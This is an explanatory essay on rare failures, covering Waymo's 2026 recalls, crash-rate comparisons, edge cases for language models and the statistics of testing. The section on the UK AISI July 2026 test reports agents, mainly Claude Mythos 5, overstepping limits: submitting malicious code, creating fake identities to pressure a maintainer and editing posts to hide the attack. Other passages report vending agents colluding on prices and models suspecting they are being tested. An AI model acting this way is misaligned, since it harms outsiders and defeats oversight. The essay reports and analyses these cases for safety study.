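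The sensors and the software that interpreted them had therefore worked, and the failure was in how the car responded. Waymo does not explain in its report why the software let the car continue. It describes the defect as limited to higher-speed roads, and the recall covers software versions going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for years before a car encountered deep water on such a road.

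On the day of the event, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The software still might not stop a car that reached deep water. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated May 11, NHTSA asked Waymo for an amended report describing the final remedy, which the company was still developing.

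### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with construction zones began in Phoenix, where one car on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones that the road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of such closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

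Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone. It also sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, which could send a car into a zone that the software had recognised. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told reporters that the car "started freaking out" near a merge, according to The Washington Times (2026).

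NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records that Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on the software. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might already be in one. Waymo also allowed remote staff to do more to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the update on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

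The problem returned when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these 11 events.

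The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, one or more police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, holding back traffic so that crews can clear debris or an accident ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

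California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective November 11. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and had kept doing so after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The order covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It stays in force until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

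Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 19, Waymo filed the closed-lane recall for 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet. At the end of November, it was still working on the final remedy and had not resumed freeway driving.

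The published accounts do not establish whether the June update failed or the autumn incidents involved kinds of closure that it did not cover. The label "construction zone" covers closures that look different, such as a closed ramp with a sign and a row of cones with gaps between them, and a fix for one may do little for the other. Either way, four months of freeway driving after the update had not shown that the problem was under control.

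### An officer hidden from view

The other November recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The defect was that a car could stop for a hand signal but then fail to stay stopped. Waymo completed the software update on November 6, before it filed the recall.

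A hand signal remains valid until the officer changes it, even if a lorry passes between the officer and the car. Software that relies mainly on current sensor data could drop the instruction when the officer is hidden from view. This is one possible explanation of the collision, though Waymo has not confirmed it. Such a fault would resemble the one in Uber's test car in Tempe, where the software discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object.

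Hogan argues that such problems follow from the social side of driving. Police, road workers and other drivers improvise, and people work out what they mean from context. Even a driver who has never seen a traffic break or learned a rule for one will usually slow down behind a police car weaving across the road with its lights on. Hogan expects companies to encounter and solve these situations one at a time. However, hand signals are common in ordinary driving and California police regularly use traffic breaks, so a company could have tested for both before opening its service.

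### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Despite these failures, Waymo states that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers reports alongside the November recalls. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars had "twelve times fewer" injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*), or about 92% fewer.

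In the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Waymo's own researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) divided the number of crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA up to January 2025 by the miles its cars had driven without a person at the wheel. They compared this rate with crash rates for human drivers with similar vehicles, on similar types of road and in the same places.

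The study divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury. The 95% confidence interval ran from 87% to 99%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the reduction. Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 types.

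There are several reasons for caution about the comparison:

- Waymo employs the researchers and supplied the mileage. The crash reports are public, however, so outsiders can repeat much of the count.
- People do not report every crash to the police. Researchers have to estimate how many are missing from the human figures, and a high estimate makes Waymo look better. This matters most for minor crashes.
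- The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat.
- Waymo can keep its cars off the road when conditions are bad, as it did after the San Antonio flood, while many people drive anyway. Matching the roads and places does not remove that difference.
- Deaths are too rare to compare at this mileage. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one in 56.7 million miles.

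These objections could reduce the advantage, but they are unlikely to account for a 96% difference. The period the study covers is a bigger limitation. It ended in January 2025, before the August 2025 software release that caused the school-bus fault and before Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. The study is therefore good evidence about ordinary city driving up to that point, but it provides none about how the cars handle freeway construction zones.

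Waymo's mileage has grown since then, with 61.5 million miles driven in California alone since 2023, according to a State Assembly document. More miles make the overall average more precise, but very few of those miles would be near closed lanes or stopped school buses.

### Why low crash rates and repeated failures can coexist

Rare conditions contribute little to the total number of crashes. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet has 0.8. Over 100 million miles, people would have 400 crashes and the fleet would have 80. Suppose another 10,000 miles run through construction zones, where people have 10 crashes per million miles and the fleet has 200. People would have 0.1 crashes there, and the fleet would have 2. The fleet crashes 20 times as often as human drivers in construction zones, but its overall reduction in crashes only falls from 80%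 to 79.5%. For the same reason, weather models had good global scores despite poor cyclone forecasts.

Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. The 12 citations for passing school buses and the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes involved no collisions, so they added nothing to Waymo's crash rate, but they may have exposed children and road workers to serious risk. A car that drives through a closed lane while the crew is at the other end of the site injures no one, but it could kill someone if it did the same when workers were nearby.

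Cars in a fleet also differ from human drivers because they share software. If one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will often read it correctly, but cars with the same software are more likely to repeat the mistake at the same place until someone intervenes. This probably explains why Waymo's failures came in groups, with five cars entering construction zones on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. Shared software also lets Waymo correct or restrict the whole fleet quickly once it knows about a fault, which nobody can do with human drivers.

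These incident counts do not show that Waymo's cars handle the same conditions worse than people do, because nobody has published how often the cars handled them correctly. Nineteen violations in Austin could be a high or low rate, depending on how many stopped school buses the cars met. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the company's report omits the figures. A fleet could break the rule less often than people do and still have a defect that its manufacturer should correct.

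A larger fleet would also meet these conditions more often. According to reports in October 2026, Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars, about 4.5 times the number in the November recalls. If mileage per car and the failure rate stayed the same, the larger fleet would have about 4.5 times as many failures, but the crash rate per mile would not change.

### Which failures were unforeseen?

Very few of these incidents were surprises in Koopman's sense, meaning situations nobody had thought of. Waymo had written software specifically for school buses, and its cars detected the floodwater. Signs and cones marked the construction zones. Drivers learn to expect such conditions, even though each makes up a small share of miles driven.

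In the school-bus case, engineers did not foresee the interaction inside the software. They could have listed "stopped school bus" as a test scenario and recorded a pass on the old version. Repeating the test on the new version could have revealed the fault, provided the bus stood still long enough for the software to decide that the car was in the bus's way.

The flood was a known condition that the software handled badly. The software had already detected potentially impassable water, so better flood recognition would not have been enough without a rule that made the car stop. The second cause of the May construction-zone incidents was similar, because the software prioritised avoiding other hazards over staying out of the closed lanes.

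The hidden officer and the traffic break are closer to unforeseen situations. Manual traffic control is uncommon, and losing sight of the officer at the wrong moment is even less common, so the combination is a corner case. Waymo may have tested hand signals only with the officer in full view. A traffic break closes a freeway without cones, signs or a fixed location, so software that relies on any of those could miss the closure. But California's police and many of the state's drivers knew about traffic breaks, so Waymo could have learned about them by asking.

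The autumn lane closures are the hardest to excuse as edge cases. Waymo had already recalled 3,871 vehicles over the same general problem, and both regulators knew about it. In ISO 21448 terms, the scenario was known and hazardous, and Waymo resumed freeway driving as if the June update had made it safe. Eight more incidents occurred before the next update and three soon after it.

Waymo's recalls mostly concern a few familiar types of failure that kept recurring, whereas in Koopman's heavy-tail argument, progress stalls because almost every failure is of a new type. However, recalls are a selective record, because a company or regulator is more likely to notice a pattern in 11 similar incidents than in 11 unrelated ones. A long tail of one-off failures could therefore exist without leading to any recalls.

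## What counts as an extreme condition for a language model?

Engineers can describe the conditions that Waymo's cars failed to handle, such as deep water or a closed lane, in terms of the road. Extreme conditions are less obvious for a language model, a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Companies offer the same model for drafting emails, tutoring children and testing the security of computer networks. No standard sets out the conditions in which a general-purpose model should work, so it has no agreed operational design domain (ODD). Its context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once, sets a hard limit on input length but doesn't determine which shorter inputs are ordinary.

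Six operating parameters cover much of the variation in how language models are used. The values in the table are illustrative, because no parameter's range has agreed limits.

| Parameter | Ordinary value | Extreme value |
|---|---|---|
| Length of input | A question or a short document | Hundreds of files that nearly fill the context window |
| Number of turns | A few messages | Hundreds of messages over several weeks |
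| Unattended actions | A few between human checks | Thousands of commands over several days |
| Words and languages | Common words in English | A string or language that barely occurs in the training data |
| Tools and permissions | Text replies only | Open internet access, passwords and the ability to run programs |
| Number of users | A small trial | Hundreds of millions of people |

Rare failures happen more often when a language model has more users, just as they do when a fleet has more cars. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, a harmful reply that occurs once in a million conversations would occur about 100 times a day.

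The other parameters tend to rise together. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next one. An agent that works alone for a day builds up a long input, takes many actions and usually needs broad permissions. Its failures are therefore often corner cases, and it can be hard to tell which parameter caused them.

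### Tokens that barely occur in training

A token that almost never appeared in training is a clear edge case for a language model. Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before training, usually by collecting character sequences that are common in a sample of text. If the training text differs from that sample, it can contain almost no examples of some tokens in the vocabulary. The numbers that represent those tokens inside the model then stay close to their random starting values.

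Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described the effects of under-trained tokens in early 2023. One token in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-3 was the username of a frequent poster on a Reddit forum where people count upwards together. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked a GPT-3 model to repeat it, the model replied with the unrelated word "distribute". Other such tokens produced evasions or insults. Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) later found under-trained tokens in many other models by looking for unusual values in the weights.

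Faulty tokens are an edge case that developers can list in full. GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a program can test every one, and developers can remove the faulty ones from the next vocabulary. Developers cannot test every input in a rare language or every unusual request, because these combine ordinary tokens in too many ways.

### Tasks spread over several messages

Suppose Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and a user asks when he will have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. Now suppose the user gives these facts one message at a time and mentions the melting last. A model that answers before that message will get three hours, and may keep that answer even after the user mentions the melting.

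In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six tasks, including programming, database queries and summaries. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in three arrangements: the original instruction, all the pieces as a list in one message, and the pieces spread over several turns. In the last arrangement, another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

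When the models received the reworded instruction as a list, they kept 95% of their original score on average, so the rewording did little harm. When they received the pieces over several turns, their average score was 39% lower than with the original instruction. Every model did worse, including the two reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The experiment measured aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on repeated runs of the same instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Spreading the task over several turns reduced aptitude by 16% on average and increased unreliability by 112%. With those changes, a model that scored 90 in good runs and 66 in bad ones would score about 76 in good runs and 25 in bad ones. GPT-4o still had a gap of about 30 points with most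 of the randomness removed from its replies.

Two turns were enough to cause the problem in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. People often add details as they go, so two turns is not an extreme condition. Standard tests had given models the whole task in one message, so they rarely covered this common way of using them.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than to a lack of ability. A training experiment supports the view that models have the ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained five small open models to wait or ask when information was missing. They then trained each model to end a conversation with the same answer it gave when it had all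 the information in one message. On mathematics problems, the models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance.

Larger and newer models still lose accuracy in many multi-turn tests, though the size of the loss varies with the task:

- When users changed or added requirements, accuracy fell by up to roughly 30% in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026). On programming tasks, GPT-5.1 often used up its 100 permitted tool calls.
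- GPT-5's score on real patients' questions fell from 75.2 to 59.0 between the first question and the first follow-up in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026).
- Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups in *ToolTurns* (2026). The model that judged the answers did not see evidence from earlier requests, so some of that drop may be a scoring error.
- GPT-5 was almost unaffected by changes in the state of the conversation in *MIRAGE* (2026), which tested the use of evidence from a user's history. Several open models did much worse as the conversation changed.

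### Safeguards in long conversations

Long conversations can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation with ChatGPT gets longer. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

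OpenAI has since announced, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* describes training with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, which reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks during long ChatGPT sessions.

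In May 2026 OpenAI reported on safety summaries, which give the model context about risks that become clear only over time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, performance on safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. These are relative improvements, so they do not show how often the model still fails. For example, a rise in safe responses from 50% to 76% would be a 52% improvement, but nearly a quarter of responses would still be unsafe. OpenAI has also described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which are necessary because single-message tests cannot detect a decline over a long conversation.

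*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) provides outside evidence on newer models, though for milder faults such as flattery and speaking as if the model were human. It gave 16 models real conversations up to each user message, and another model judged their replies. Grok 4.7 did best and GPT-6 Astra came second. Grok 4.7 still showed at least one fault in 39% of conversations, compared with 32% of replies to opening messages. The figure for conversations is higher partly because each check covers several replies.

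The models ranked similarly, but not identically, on opening messages and whole conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th on whole conversations, mainly because they flattered users and spoke as if they were human far more often in the conversations. The newer Opus 5.5 ranked fourth on opening messages and fifth on whole conversations. Someone who chose between the older models based on their opening replies could therefore have picked one that behaved worse later.

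### Long runs without supervision

An agent can work for a long time without user messages. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test designed by Backlund and Petersson of the AI testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business by ordering stock, setting prices and collecting money. Every model had some runs that went wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops of irrelevant messages. The breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a lack of space was probably not the main cause.

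Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes similar trouble in real businesses, where agents handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

The current version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each run lasts a simulated year, and the score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

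In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about 18% of the human estimate, although a business with two rivals should earn less than one with none. The models could email one another and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The agents could manage a business for a simulated year, but the length of the run gave them time to develop a different kind of misconduct.

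Errors can also build up in the document a model is editing. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields and asked for pairs of edits in which the second reverses the first. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merged them again. The result should match the original, so any difference in content is an error.

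After 20 edits, the three best models had damaged an average of 25% of the content. Similarity to the original documents was 80.9 out of 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5 for GPT-5.4. Each edit took place in a fresh session, so a long conversation could not have caused the damage, but the document the model received already contained the errors from earlier edits. Longer documents and irrelevant files made the damage worse.

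Short tests were a poor guide to long runs. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. The type of document also mattered, since 17 of the 19 models edited Python code without loss. An agent that is reliable over a long programming task may therefore ruin a financial report over a long series of edits.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

The most serious failure in a long run occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks, using an exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

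In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and sent people messages and files meant to make them or their AI coding tools run harmful code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert about unusual network traffic, and its investigation found no resulting harm.

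UK AISI identified several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the intended limits. But agents also attacked in some runs where they had the information they needed. The institute had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had thought this unnecessary for models with safety training.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this mattered by replaying the incident with simulated tools. When an agent's history becomes too long, software replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They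 then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the attack.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, including those with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued it in 3 of 25 samples. The model's correct answers about an action were therefore poor evidence of what it would do in the middle of a long task.

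Mythos 5 also gave weak reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For instance, it found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They see this as a sign of motivated reasoning, probably driven by training that rewards completing tasks, but they did not have enough information about Anthropic's training to confirm it.

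The same researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each with a cybersecurity task and a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
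| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might attack if the attack were easier. The newest models' results are also hard to interpret, because their lower attack rates may partly reflect suspicion about the test. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, and Anthropic's newer models suspected that their conduct was being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did.

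### Was the attack an edge case?

In terms of operating parameters, the July test was a corner case because the agents had unusually broad permissions, worked unattended for a long time and faced a very hard task. UK AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under specific conditions and cannot estimate how likely they are under other conditions. Its later scenarios all involved cybersecurity, so they do not establish that likelihood either.

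Under those conditions, however, the behaviour was not rare. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its original runs and attempted an attack in most of the later scenarios. The setting was not unusual for the institute, because its cyber tests normally allowed open internet access at the time.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search, covering roughly 481 million transcripts from the company's tests and training. It found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and nothing else as severe. All four were separate from the UK AISI case. That is a far lower rate, about one in 120 million. But automated checks for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, so in most of the others the model probably had no way to reach a real system. Even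 if a model attacked in 20% of runs with open access, the overall rate would be only one in five million if one run in a million had such access.

The evidence therefore suggests that Mythos 5's attacks in cybersecurity tasks were ordinary behaviour that a rare setting exposed. If companies routinely gave a similar model the same permissions for such work, these attacks could become common.

### Limits that have moved

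Some extreme conditions have become less of a problem as models improved. Under-trained tokens are mostly no longer a problem for developers who check their vocabularies. In the document experiment, GPT-5.4 did about as well after 20 edits as the older GPT-5 did after six. People can therefore delegate longer tasks before the damage reaches a given level, but they may respond by delegating even longer ones. The improvement in multi-turn conversation is less clear, because the newer tests use different tasks and their results cannot be compared directly with the 39% loss measured in 2025.

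The trend for permissions has been the opposite. In the simulated scenarios, the share of runs with an attempted attack rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because more capable models can overcome practical barriers that stopped earlier ones. Anthropic's later models went against this trend, though the caveat about suspected tests applies.

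The same condition can also become hazardous as models become more capable. UK AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and acknowledged that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It now requires a specific justification before giving an agent internet access.

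## How much can testing establish about rare failures?

A system that passes every test may still fail once in a million uses, because a small number of tests would probably miss such a rare failure. Testers can calculate the highest failure rate that remains plausible after the system passes them all. For rare and serious failures, this limit is often too high to be reassuring, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from the same number of tests.

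### The rule of three

If a system fails each trial with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Testers who have seen no failures can ask how large p could be before a clean result became surprising. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the limit is the value of p that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

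p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is often called the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3%, because a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 trials are too few to establish that. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials would pass all 1,000 about 90% of the time, so a clean result does little to distinguish it from a system that never fails.

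The upper bound on the failure rate in a rare condition depends only on the trials in that condition. If 10 of the 1,000 trials took place in fog, the bound for fog is about 26%.

### Miles needed to measure road deaths

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, *Driving to Safety*, applied this calculation to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph (40 km/h) would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

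Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than putting an upper limit on it. Random variation in a count is roughly the square root of the count, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. At the death rate of human drivers, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number. Safer cars would have to drive even further because they would have fewer deaths per mile.

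The death rate and the size of driverless fleets have changed since 2016. The US rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), and 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate a death rate below 1.02. If one, two or three deaths occur during that driving, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, 6.3 or 7.8.

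| Deaths during the test | Miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 294 million | 1.4 years |
| 1 | 465 million | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 617 million | 3.0 years |
| 3 | 760 million | 3.6 years |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven just over 270 million miles without a person at the wheel. RAND's measure counts every death, whoever caused the crash, so Waymo's record includes one person's death in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car. With that death counted, Waymo would need at least 465 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 2.8 deaths in 270 million miles, which is too few for a firm comparison.

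A test that RAND considered impossible for the fleets of 2016 is now feasible, but only for the weaker goal. The stronger goal, estimating a death rate of 1.02 per 100 million miles to within 20%, would take 9.4 billion miles, or about 45 years at 4 million miles a week. The 20,000-car fleet that Waymo reportedly plans could do it in about 10 years.

The national death rate is also a lenient benchmark for Waymo. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, and urban roads have fewer deaths per mile than rural ones. A lower benchmark would raise the mileage in every row of the table.

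Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and showing that a vehicle does no worse than this takes only 3.9 million miles without an injury. That is why Waymo's researchers could find clear differences in injury crashes after 56.7 million miles but could not compare deaths.

### Software that must almost never fail

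Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same limit decades earlier. A common target in aviation is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate requires 3 billion hours without a failure. This would take 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers running in parallel.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered whether separate teams could avoid the problem by writing several versions of the program and letting the versions vote. This would make testing practical if the versions failed independently, because two versions that each failed once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But showing that two versions almost never fail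 together takes as much testing as showing that one version almost never fails. Knight and Leveson had already found in a 1986 experiment that separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Learned models can share errors too, as the three AI weather models did on record-breaking events.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what an observer should believe after a system has run for T hours without failing, if the observer began with no information about its failure rate. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

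T / (T + t)

If t equals T, the chance is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure justify only even odds that the next thousand will also be failure-free. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch a billion hours without a failure. A shorter test could be enough for somebody who already had strong reasons from outside the test to trust the software.

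These arguments apply to testing a system from the outside. They do not rule out proofs, or exhaustive checks of finite data such as the stored advice in ACAS X.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the software stays the same, that conditions in use match those in the test, and that trials are independent, none of which holds for driverless taxis.

Waymo updates its software regularly, so its 270 million miles come from many versions. If each release stayed in service for eight weeks and the fleet drove 4 million miles a week, a single release would cover 32 million miles. If nobody died in those miles, the upper bound would be 9.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the US rate. Discarding all earlier mileage would be too strict, because successive releases share most of their code. But to rely on that mileage, engineers need evidence that a change has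 left the old behaviour intact, and the release that caused the school-bus fault did not leave it intact.

Operating conditions also change. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of service area in five places within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Miles driven before an expansion are weaker evidence about streets the cars have not driven, and the amount of this weaker evidence grows with the service.

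Tests that resemble one another are not independent. If engineers simulate 100 situations ten times each and the software responds identically to every repeat, the 1,000 runs amount to only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% rather than 0.3%. Cars that share software can also fail together, as when five Waymo cars drove into construction zones on the same day. Counting those failures as five independent events would overstate the precision of the estimated failure rate.

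### Importance sampling

Testers can reduce the number of trials by making dangerous situations more common in the test and then correcting for having done so. This technique is called importance sampling. Let f(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure counts with a weight of

w(x) = f(x) / q(x)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of test runs. If a situation is 1,000 times as common in the test as in use, a failure in it has a weight of one thousandth.

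Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1% of those cases. The true rate of such collisions is one per million trips. Engineers who simulated ordinary trips would need 50 million of them to see about 50 collisions. Instead, they make a pedestrian step out in half of 10,000 simulated trips, which gives 5,000 such encounters and about 50 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

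50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000001

This is the correct rate of one in a million, with a random error of about 14%, from one five-thousandth of the runs.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. The other 5,000 simulated trips had no pedestrian stepping out. Suppose the car also has an unknown fault that causes a collision on one ordinary trip in 100,000. Those 5,000 trips have only about a 5% chance of including such a collision, so the engineers would probably report one collision per million trips when the true figure is 11. Their error estimate of 14% would not account for the missed fault. By the rule of three, 5,000 ordinary trips without a collision cannot exclude a failure rate of 0.06%, which is 600 times the reported rate.

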